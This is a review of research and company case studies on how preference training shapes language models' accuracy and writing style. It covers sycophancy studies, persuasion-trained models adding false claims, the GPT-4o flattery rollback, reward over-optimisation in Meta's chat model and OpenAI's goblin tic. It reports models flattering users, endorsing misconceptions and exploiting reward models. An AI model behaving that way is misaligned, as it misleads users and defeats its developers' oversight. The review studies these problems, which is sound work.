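The biographies fit the first outcome, because their ratings rose while the share of correct claims fell. On the AlpacaEval questions, the share of correct claims rose, but each answer also contained about six more false claims. The share matters more to someone looking up one detail, while the number of false claims matters more to someone copying the whole answer into a report.

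Most of the added text made no factual claims. On the two broader sets of questions, answers grew by about two-thirds, but the number of claims grew by only 26% and 17%. The judge's preference for the longer answers may therefore have had little to do with their extra information.

Lin and colleagues then added preference pairs in which the winner was the answer with the larger share of claims that a retrieval system could verify. The resulting policy made 13% to 17% fewer wrong claims than the ordinary DPO policy on all three sets. It also won 51.7% of comparisons against that policy, so accuracy improved without lowering ratings. Training only on the added pairs reduced wrong claims further, but the win rate fell to 40.8%.

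Training a model to prefer the more accurate answer can also make it less accurate. In a pilot study with a 7-billion-parameter model, the preferred biographies were written with the ability to look facts up, and the rejected ones were written by the same model without it. The preferred biographies were much more accurate, yet DPO on these pairs raised the number of wrong claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9. Lin and colleagues think the model learned to write about things outside its knowledge. When the model wrote both answers without looking facts up and a factuality score chose the winner, mistakes fell slightly.

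### Agreement in place of correction

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its early assistant. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a regression estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, and truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

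The researchers then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a short correction 95% of the time. These corrections gave no reasons, so that figure partly reflects a preference for explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the persuasive answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred explained corrections overall and were less reliable on the harder misconceptions. They had no internet access, and they didn't hold the mistaken belief themselves. A rater who did might be even more inclined to choose agreement.

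Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to whether users said they liked a text, and it more often repeated users' wrong claims about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, both that second error and the tendency to change factual answers to match the user's beliefs became less common. These results don't fit neatly into any of the three outcomes. They show that raters reward both agreement and truth, and that which increases more depends on the starting model and the training method.

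Newer evidence suggests that preference training isn't the only source of the problem. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. The habit of giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. The comparison covered both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the habit seems to begin before raters compare any answers. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

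Sycophancy is also a loose term. The review *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring it and notes that current research doesn't test how people perceive the answers. This gap matters for claims about flattery, but less when a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Training for an audience

Raters who judge an advertisement or a political message may not be looking for accuracy at all. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who each commented on two messages and chose one. The policy learned to imitate the majority's choice, and in one version it also learned to predict the comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims. The results for that version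 are:

| Messages | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Five of the six rows fit the first outcome, but most of the changes are small. The tests used 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, so the increase for Qwen's sales pitches is about four messages, which could easily be chance. Only the near-tripling for Qwen's social media posts is clearly too large to be chance. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate.

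The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% relative rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. One method raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 points and false claims by 5.7%, while the other raised the win rate by 5.9 points and false claims by 14%.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, and they preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Real readers therefore shared the simulated audience's preference in the one case tested. El and Zou did not train a control group on randomly chosen winners, so some of the false claims may have come from training on machine-written messages and not from pleasing an audience. They also trained for only one round.

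### Several rounds with unreliable raters

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, measured accuracy over repeated rounds of preference training while varying the quality of the comparisons. They first fine-tuned a model on example answers written by a smaller, less capable one. In each round, the model wrote two new answers per prompt, a small rater model chose between them, and DPO trained the model further on those choices. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

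With the unreliable rater, several rounds of DPO brought little or no improvement, and sometimes performance fell. To find the cause, the researchers repeated the mathematics experiment with a rater that was always correct, and with an equal mixture of the two raters. After four rounds with the correct rater, a weaker penalty β consistently gave higher accuracy. But a weak penalty made the policy worse when the rater was unreliable, and only a fairly strong one allowed any improvement.

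At any given penalty, the starting model, the task and the number of rounds stayed the same and only the rater's reliability differed, so the comparison shows the effect of the rater, not of repetition. The study doesn't report whether the small rater gave later answers higher marks, so it can't show that ratings rose while accuracy stayed flat.

Ye and colleagues proposed using the comparisons to correct the example answers instead. Their method, iterative label refinement, splits the examples in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then answers the prompts from the other half. The rater compares each new answer with the existing example, and the answers the rater prefers can replace up to 15% of the examples per round. The method then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the revised examples, using ordinary supervised training.

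A simple calculation shows when the examples improve. Suppose that in n₁ cases only the existing example is correct, that in n₂ cases only the new answer is correct, and that the rater chooses correctly with probability q. If every winning answer replaced its rival, the number of correct examples would change by

$$q\,n_2 - (1-q)\,n_1$$

With n₁ at 100, n₂ at 200 and q at 60%, the set gains 120 correct answers and loses 40, a net gain of 80. If n₁ and n₂ are both 150, the net gain falls to 30. If the existing examples are better, with n₁ at 200 and n₂ at 100, the same rater causes a net loss of 20. An unreliable rater can therefore improve the set if the new answers are good enough, but they have to be better after each round of improvement.

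Refinement beat DPO on all the tasks under unreliable supervision, and accuracy kept rising over the rounds. Refinement also moved the model further from its starting point than DPO did, even after one round, so a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself. Each new model started without its predecessor's weights, much like the resets that worked for Wolf and colleagues. The comparisons still mattered, since performance fell when the researchers replaced examples without asking a rater.

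Another experiment ran two rounds with human raters, who had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison of answers to everyday instructions. DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly and then levelled off, while refinement continued to improve. This pattern was closest to the experiments with a reliable rater, so the human raters probably judged these easy answers well despite the short time. GPT-4o scored the results by preference, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than the mathematics tests.

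### Several rounds with an answer key

When a program can check the answer, repeated preference training usually improves accuracy. *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, and programming. In each round, the latest model answered every problem 50 times, and DPO trained it to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. In all 12 combinations of model and test, the best round beat the starting model by 0.4 to 9.2 percentage points. Accuracy usually levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

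Wu and colleagues found that repeated DPO did better than repeatedly imitating correct answers in the eight cases where more than half of the starting model's sampled answers were correct, and worse in the four cases where fewer were. A model may learn little from a preference between two of its answers when it rarely writes a good one.

But as accuracy on the tests rose, the models' solutions became less varied, and they did worse on problems unlike those in training. The researchers call this self-improvement reversal. Checking answers against a key keeps accuracy from falling on the problems it covers, but doesn't reward variety or performance on other problems. No one rated the answers, so we can't tell from this study whether they became more or less appealing.

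Other work also shows that repeated preference training does not necessarily reduce accuracy. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a similar loop that also trains the policy to imitate the winning answers, and this method outperformed standard DPO and supervised fine-tuning. *Mars-PO* (2024) reports that accuracy on reasoning problems generally rose over three rounds, with slight dips between some of them. *LegalDrill* (2026) cites five studies from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that repeated DPO on new answers can improve reasoning.

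### Do rounds or raters decide the outcome?

| Study | What decided the winner | Rounds | Ratings | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models or two easy tests | 1 | Up | Almost unchanged |
| Wen and colleagues, control | Correct answers | 1 | Slightly up or down | Up |
| Lin and colleagues, ordinary DPO | The policy's own grades | 1 | Up | More wrong claims; share correct up or down |
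| El and Zou | Simulated audience | 1 | Up | More false claims in five of six cases |
| Ye and colleagues | Unreliable small model | Several | Not reported | Little change or down |
| Ye and colleagues | Correct answers | 4 | Not reported | Up with a suitable penalty |
| Wu and colleagues | Correct answers | Several | Not reported | Up, then level |

Accuracy fell in single rounds of training when raters didn't check it, and rose over several rounds when they did. This suggests that whether accuracy rises or falls depends mainly on the raters, while repetition may affect how much it changes.

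A small model shows how this could work. Suppose that a policy has two ways of answering a hard question, a plain correct answer and an impressive wrong one. The rater notices the mistake with probability d and then chooses the correct answer. Otherwise, the rater chooses the impressive answer with probability s. The correct answer wins with probability

$$P(\text{correct wins}) = 1 - s(1-d)$$

If s is 90%, raters must catch more than 44% of the mistakes for the correct answer to win more than half of the comparisons. In the table, both answers start out equally common, and each round of training continues from the previous round's policy, with β set to 1.

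| Mistakes caught | Correct answers after 1 round | Correct answers after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 95% |
| 44% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 37% | 7% |

The same five rounds nearly eliminate wrong answers in one case and correct answers in the other.

Accuracy is most likely to fall while ratings rise on questions that the policy can't answer well. If the policy could write an answer that was both correct and impressive, that answer would be rated above one that was only correct or only impressive, and style and accuracy would improve together. When it doesn't know the answer, an impressive mistake may be the highest-rated answer it can write. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a policy trained with ordinary DPO wrote a detailed biography of a little-known actress that contained many false claims, while the policy trained partly on factual pairs wrote a shorter one.

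Raters' ability to catch mistakes can also change as the policy changes. In Wen and colleagues' first reading experiment, evaluators caught 59% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained and 35% afterwards. In the small model, a fall that large would be enough to turn improvement into decline. The comparison is only rough, because the evaluators judged single answers and the value of s is invented. But it shows how the number of rounds could matter even with the same raters. Early rounds might improve accuracy while making the remaining mistakes harder to see, and later rounds might then reward those mistakes. Collecting fresh comparisons from the same people wouldn't prevent this.

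None of these studies measured how many mistakes raters caught after each of several training rounds. If raters caught fewer mistakes in later rounds on equally difficult questions, researchers could give them more time, reference material or an answer key to test whether better checking restores accuracy with the same number of rounds.

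## What has happened across successive released models?

Released products show how preference training affects larger models with real users, which most of the experiments lacked. But companies change many things between releases, so it is hard to tell which change altered the writing. OpenAI's investigation of its models' goblin metaphors is the most detailed public attempt to find out.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

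After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked the team to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The text of OpenAI's post gives only relative increases. A 175% increase could mean going from 4 mentions in 100,000 answers to 11, or from 4 in 100 to 11. The company didn't find the level especially alarming at the time, which suggests it was low.

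Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found most of them in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest:

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78$$

Training may not fully explain this gap. The hidden instructions for Nerdy told the model to use language playfully and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI thinks these instructions partly explain the habit, and even a model never rewarded for mentioning goblins might mention them more often when given these instructions.

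To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. That percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, and OpenAI reports neither the size of the difference nor the number of datasets.

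Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks, but the answers could still differ in other ways. A playful answer is more likely to mention a goblin, and the reward was supposed to favour playful answers, so the higher scores may have come from the style rather than the word. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the answer, but it doesn't mention such a test in the post.

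In either case, training on this reward would make mentions of goblins more common. The distinction affects the fix, because a reward for playfulness could produce another tic once the goblins are gone. OpenAI found related habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it doesn't directly explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. During training, OpenAI tracked how often goblins were mentioned with and without the instructions and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, one rate might rise from 1% to 3% while the other rises from 0.01% to 0.03%.

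We would expect this pattern if the policy learned to favor creature words in general, since a fixed bonus multiplies the odds of any rare word by the same factor. But another part of the training could have raised both rates. A second run from the same checkpoint without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one. It concludes only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from the Nerdy training.

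The other proposed route is through the training data. OpenAI used answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a model could learn a tic by imitating answers that had earned a reward. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI's post gives no count and describes no comparison with a model trained on filtered examples, so the share of GPT-5.5's goblin mentions that came from this source is unknown.

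GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy out of the comparison. Nerdy's instructions alone can't explain that increase. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, but retiring it removed the prompt and did not change the model's training.

OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, so the company instructed Codex to avoid goblins and similar creatures unless the user's question clearly called for them. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people noticed that instruction after GPT-5.5 came out, and their discussion apparently led to OpenAI's post. OpenAI published the post about a week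 after the release, too early to check in a later model whether the fix had worked.

The goblins fit the definition of drift well because nobody asked for them and they increased over several releases. They are a less certain example of preference training because OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a model trained on comparisons. They are also an ambiguous example of novelty, since a goblin is improbable in an answer about programming, but a model that keeps mentioning goblins is becoming repetitive. OpenAI reports no measure of accuracy, so we can't conclude from this case that novelty replaced accuracy.

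### Style across 15 versions of Meta's model

Meta's CharacterFlywheel project provides a more continuous record because the team measured the same features in successive versions. Nie and colleagues report that the team fine-tunes each version from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model instead of from the previous version. This approach resembles the resets that worked in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

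Earlier tendencies can return through the training data after a reset. Meta has a model write several answers to each prompt from real users, then keeps the best one as a training example if the reward model scores it highly enough. Meta repeats this selection for every version, so a feature the reward model overrates can accumulate in the examples.

The team tried to prevent this by filtering out preference pairs whose answers differed too much in features such as length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would be less likely to learn from those differences. It also compared how often features such as emojis and phrases like "I feel like" appeared in winning and losing answers, and in answers that the selection step accepted and rejected. The team then checked the model's own answers after each stage of training.

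| Version | Answers with a list | Answers with an emoji | Average length in tokens | MMLU (general knowledge) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 25.1% | 53 | 72.3% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 20.5% | 59 | 80.1% | 54.8% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 22.7% | 68 | 83.2% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 20.2% | 45 | 84.1% | 69.0% |
| 12 | 9.9% | 16.7% | 50 | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| 14 | 13.2% | Not reported | 41 | 84.5% | 55.8% |

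These figures come from the paper's appendix, and they contradict its main text. The text describes emoji use as the feature that changed most, by 238.5%, with a spike in versions 11 and 12 that the team later corrected. In the appendix, emoji use was lower in those versions than in version 10 or any of the first eight. The 238.5% rise exactly matches the appendix's figures for lists, which went from 3.9% to 13.2%. Emoji use fell from 27.8% in version 1 to 16.7% in version 12, a drop of 39.9%, which is the figure the text gives for violations of instructions. The labels on the percentages were probably mixed up, so the emoji spike may never have happened.

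Lists are the better candidate for drift. From version 10 onward, the share of answers with a list rose or held steady in every version for which Meta reports it. Meta had tried to limit the influence of length and emojis on its reward model, and both declined overall while lists became more common. This looks like the problem Lamparth and colleagues found, where suppressing one feature strengthens another. The evidence is only suggestive, because Meta gives length and emojis as examples of what it filtered and may have filtered lists too. Lists also didn't reach a stylistic extreme, since fewer than one answer in seven contained one even in version 14.

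In a smaller experiment, the team tested whether hiding a feature from the reward model would stop that feature from becoming more common. They removed every emoji from each answer before scoring it, so the reward model couldn't reward emojis directly. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

Nie and colleagues attribute the rise in emojis to the conversation history, because models imitate the style of earlier messages. That explains why a model would use some emojis, but less clearly why it would use more as training went on. The reward model may also have favoured a warm tone, and emojis came with it. Removing emojis from the prompts as well would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run. Meta did start cleaning its training prompts, and a program that removed stock phrases such as "OMG"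 and "mind blown" helped cut repetitive phrases by 60% in live conversations.

### Did Meta's model become less accurate?

Most benchmark scores rose across the versions, even though the team was training for engagement. Between versions 2 and 14, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80.0% to 93.6%, and the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 26.5% to 44.2%.

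Some of these gains probably came from better starting models. Meta didn't release Llama 3.1 until July 2024, so the first versions must have started from an older model. The team also mixed in Llama's own training data to protect the benchmark scores. From version 8 to version 14, the gains were much smaller, with GSM8K up by 0.4 points and GPQA by 2.2.

The exception was programming, where the MBPP score fell from 70.0% to 55.8% over those six versions. The score on HumanEval, another programming test, began and ended at 76.2%. A drop on one test out of several is weak evidence that engagement replaced accuracy.

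Version 7 did, however, score lower than Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size on all eight tests in the comparison, including 50.5% against 68.0% on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Specialising in social chat may have weakened its performance on such tests, but any loss didn't keep growing with each new version. None of these tests measures whether the model told users the truth in ordinary conversation.

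### A warning from version 12

Before each release, Meta calculated how often its reward model preferred the new version's answers to the old version's, separately for prompts from real users and prompts from internal testing. The week-long trial on real users then measured engagement depth, the average amount of activity among people who used the product at all.

| Version | Reward-model win rate, user prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts | Change in engagement depth |
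|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts and was the only one of the six to lose engagement depth. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%, so the loss was probably real but may have been very small. Nie and colleagues interpret the result as over-optimisation, in which the policy learned to score highly on the kind of prompts best covered by the reward model's training data, while its scores on internal prompts fell.

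Meta's team then decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%, so that the policy would stay where the reward model's scores are still reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.62 points, and a 70.7% win rate to a lead of 0.88.

The record doesn't support a sharp boundary at 65%. Version 11 was above it and did very well. The paper says versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% and also gained engagement. Elsewhere, the paper gives the limit as 70%. The large gap between the two win rates in version 12 may be a better warning sign, although any rule based on one failure is uncertain.

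Limiting how far each version moves also doesn't limit the total movement across versions. If every new version beat the previous one 60% of the time, the fifth would beat the starting version about 88% of the time under a fixed reward model. This is only a rough guide, because Meta keeps retraining its reward models.

The problem was hard to see in the measured style features. Between versions 11 and 12, average length and emoji use hardly changed, and lists became slightly more common. A policy can therefore exploit its reward model without an obvious jump in any feature that developers usually count.

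### How flattery passed OpenAI's tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made the model conspicuously sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

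The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward penalises flattery by 0.2 points and three separate changes each reward it by 0.1. Any one change alone leaves a net penalty of 0.1, so a round of training with β at 0.1 cuts the odds of flattery to 37% of their old value. All three together produce a net bonus of 0.1, so the same round multiplies the odds by 2.7. Tests of each change on its own would miss this increase.

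OpenAI could see the training but hasn't published tests of the separate changes, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Meta's experience with similar data makes it more credible. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but rewarded the final answer, so a model trained to predict their ratings learned to prefer wordy replies. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people and chatbots exchange compliments. After these findings and the failure of version 12, Meta used predicted thumbs-ups to help select training examples, but not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

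OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But the company had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts.

The first of the company's two accounts, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy praise in one conversation but trust the model less after a month of it, and a thumbs-up records only the first reaction. Quickly collecting more of these ratings would repeat the mistake, so OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if user trials looked good.

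The episode shows ratings and quality diverging in a real product, but it can't show the effect of repeated preference training because it was a sudden change in one release that OpenAI reversed within days. The change was also toward agreement and reassurance, which are among the most familiar chatbot behaviors, rather than toward novelty.

### Do preferences explain overused words?

Many readers associate chatbots with words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether human feedback caused chatbots to overuse these words. They first had two versions of a small Llama model complete 9,853 medical abstracts from their opening halves. One was the base model, and the other was the "Instruct" version, which had also gone through preference training.

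The Instruct version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and the verb "underscore" 125 times per million, compared with 4.3. The first ratio is so large partly because the base model produced "nuanced" only once or twice in 2.3 million words. But the Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its output than in the real abstracts.

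This comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the Instruct version had also been trained on examples of following instructions. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people like the inflated words. They had the model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts, then chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that contained many of these words and one that contained few. They recruited 400 people in African, Asian and other countries where companies often hire raters. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 4,039 choices between paired versions.

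Participants picked the version with more of the inflated words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.1 points. If this small preference is real, it could matter a great deal, because one round of training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of that style by 2.6.

That result is somewhat uncertain. The main test treated every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20 choices and everyone's pairs came from the same set of 30. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between pairs, gave the same estimate of 52.4%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which would give a 95% interval of 49% to 56%. That interval includes an even split.

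The most inflated word, "nuanced", also fits the explanation badly. When the wordier version in a pair contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the experiment and suggest that people may have come to recognise the word as typical of chatbots. Raters who worked before it had that reputation could have liked it. The study didn't train a model on the participants' choices, so it can't show that their preferences would lead a model to overuse the same words. Its evidence that preference training is the cause is suggestive at best.

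### Em dashes and other signatures

Punctuation shows even more clearly that different companies' training can push a habit in different directions. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 models from five companies for essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of machine writing. Eight human-written essays averaged 3.2 em dashes per 1,000 words, with individual essays ranging from 0.3 to 17.1.

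| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | After an instruction to write plain prose without formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

Across the three OpenAI models, in order of release, em dashes more than doubled and then almost disappeared, so there was no consistent trend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company adjusted their frequency in response to users' preferences, so the increase may have been deliberate rather than drift.

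Freeburg argues that models first learn to use em dashes from text written in Markdown, where dashes often separate items, and that preference training then strengthens or weakens the habit. The only direct evidence is a comparison of a base Llama model with its fine-tuned version. The base model wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the fine-tuned version wrote none in 9,241. Four dashes are too few to establish much, and the number fell after fine-tuning instead of rising. Differences between companies show that training decisions matter, but companies differ in their data, example answers and hidden instructions as well as in their preference training.

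The sentence pattern "not X but Y" is another common complaint. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) considers human feedback the probable main source, but acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compared human text only with finished models. *Not X, but When* (2026) found evidence that complicates this explanation in a study of the Mandarin version of the pattern. Commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human text. Among 12 smaller open models, including some trained with DPO, the highest rate was 1.4 and ten were below 0.5. DPO alone evidently doesn't produce the pattern in every model. In commercial models, the cause might be their size, their data or a different kind of reward.

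Measures of the writing as a whole show that training has a large effect, but not which stage is responsible. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base and fully trained models the same human-written openings and kept only continuations about as long as the human original. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 98.5% of the trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'.

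Anand and colleagues also measured how much of each text appeared word for word in a large collection of text from before 2023. For each word, they found the longest matching passage that began there, then averaged the lengths. In all five kinds of writing they tested, human text matched most, base models' text less and trained models' text least. By this measure, the trained models' wording was new in the narrow sense that fewer people had used the same sequences before, but their style was highly uniform, and a program could recognise it almost every time.

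### How strong is the causal evidence?

| Case | Who or what supplied the reward | Releases studied | Change in the writing | Evidence that preferences caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's goblins | A reward for a playful personality | Several, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | A favourite metaphor grew and spread | Good for a link with the reward, weaker for the spread |
| Meta's chat model | Annotators' choices, through reward models | 15 | More lists, fewer emojis, shorter answers | Weak, because data and methods changed between versions |
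| GPT-4o update | Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other signals | 1 | More flattery and agreement | Plausible, but without published tests of each change |
| Overused words | Unknown for the model; recruited participants in the test | One base model and its trained version | Some words became far more common | Weak to moderate |
| Em dashes | Unknown | 12 models, including several from OpenAI | Rates rose and fell, depending on the company | Weak |

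The goblin case is the only one where a feature grew over several releases and a named reward favoured it. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of two models trained from the same checkpoint, one with that reward and one without, which would separate the reward's effect from everything else that changed. Roe and colleagues' controlled runs show that continued training can amplify a planted habit, which makes OpenAI's account more believable but doesn't confirm it.

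Only Meta's record includes accuracy scores for successive versions. Meta is also where annotators' choices most clearly drove the training and where the team corrected problems most actively. The lack of runaway style may therefore be due as much to the team's monitoring as to the annotators' tastes.

### The habits that nobody reports

Companies rarely explain a model's writing habits publicly unless users have already noticed them. Frequent mentions of goblins became a public joke before OpenAI explained them, and the GPT-4o update drew complaints within days. We can't tell from these cases how often preference training changes a model's writing, because nobody knows how many rewards had no such effect or how many habits went unnoticed.

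The published cases also favour strange habits over ordinary ones, so they probably make drift toward novelty look more common than it is. Users easily notice a goblin in a programming answer and enjoy sharing it. Few would complain if the model's sentences became slightly more predictable with each release, which is the change to expect if raters prefer familiar text.

Searching through many features after the fact can also produce false trends. Suppose a company tracks 1,000 words over five releases and their rates vary at random. About one word in 120 would rise at every release, which would give roughly eight words with a steady upward trend. This can't explain the goblins, which are too concentrated in one personality, but it could easily explain a less dramatic trend in another word.

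Researchers could reduce both problems by choosing a list of features in advance and measuring them in every release, whether or not anyone has complained. They can do this without a company's cooperation. Freeburg measured 12 models with ordinary prompts, and anyone can repeat them on each new model while the older ones are still available. Finding the cause would still require information about the rewards and training data that only the companies have.
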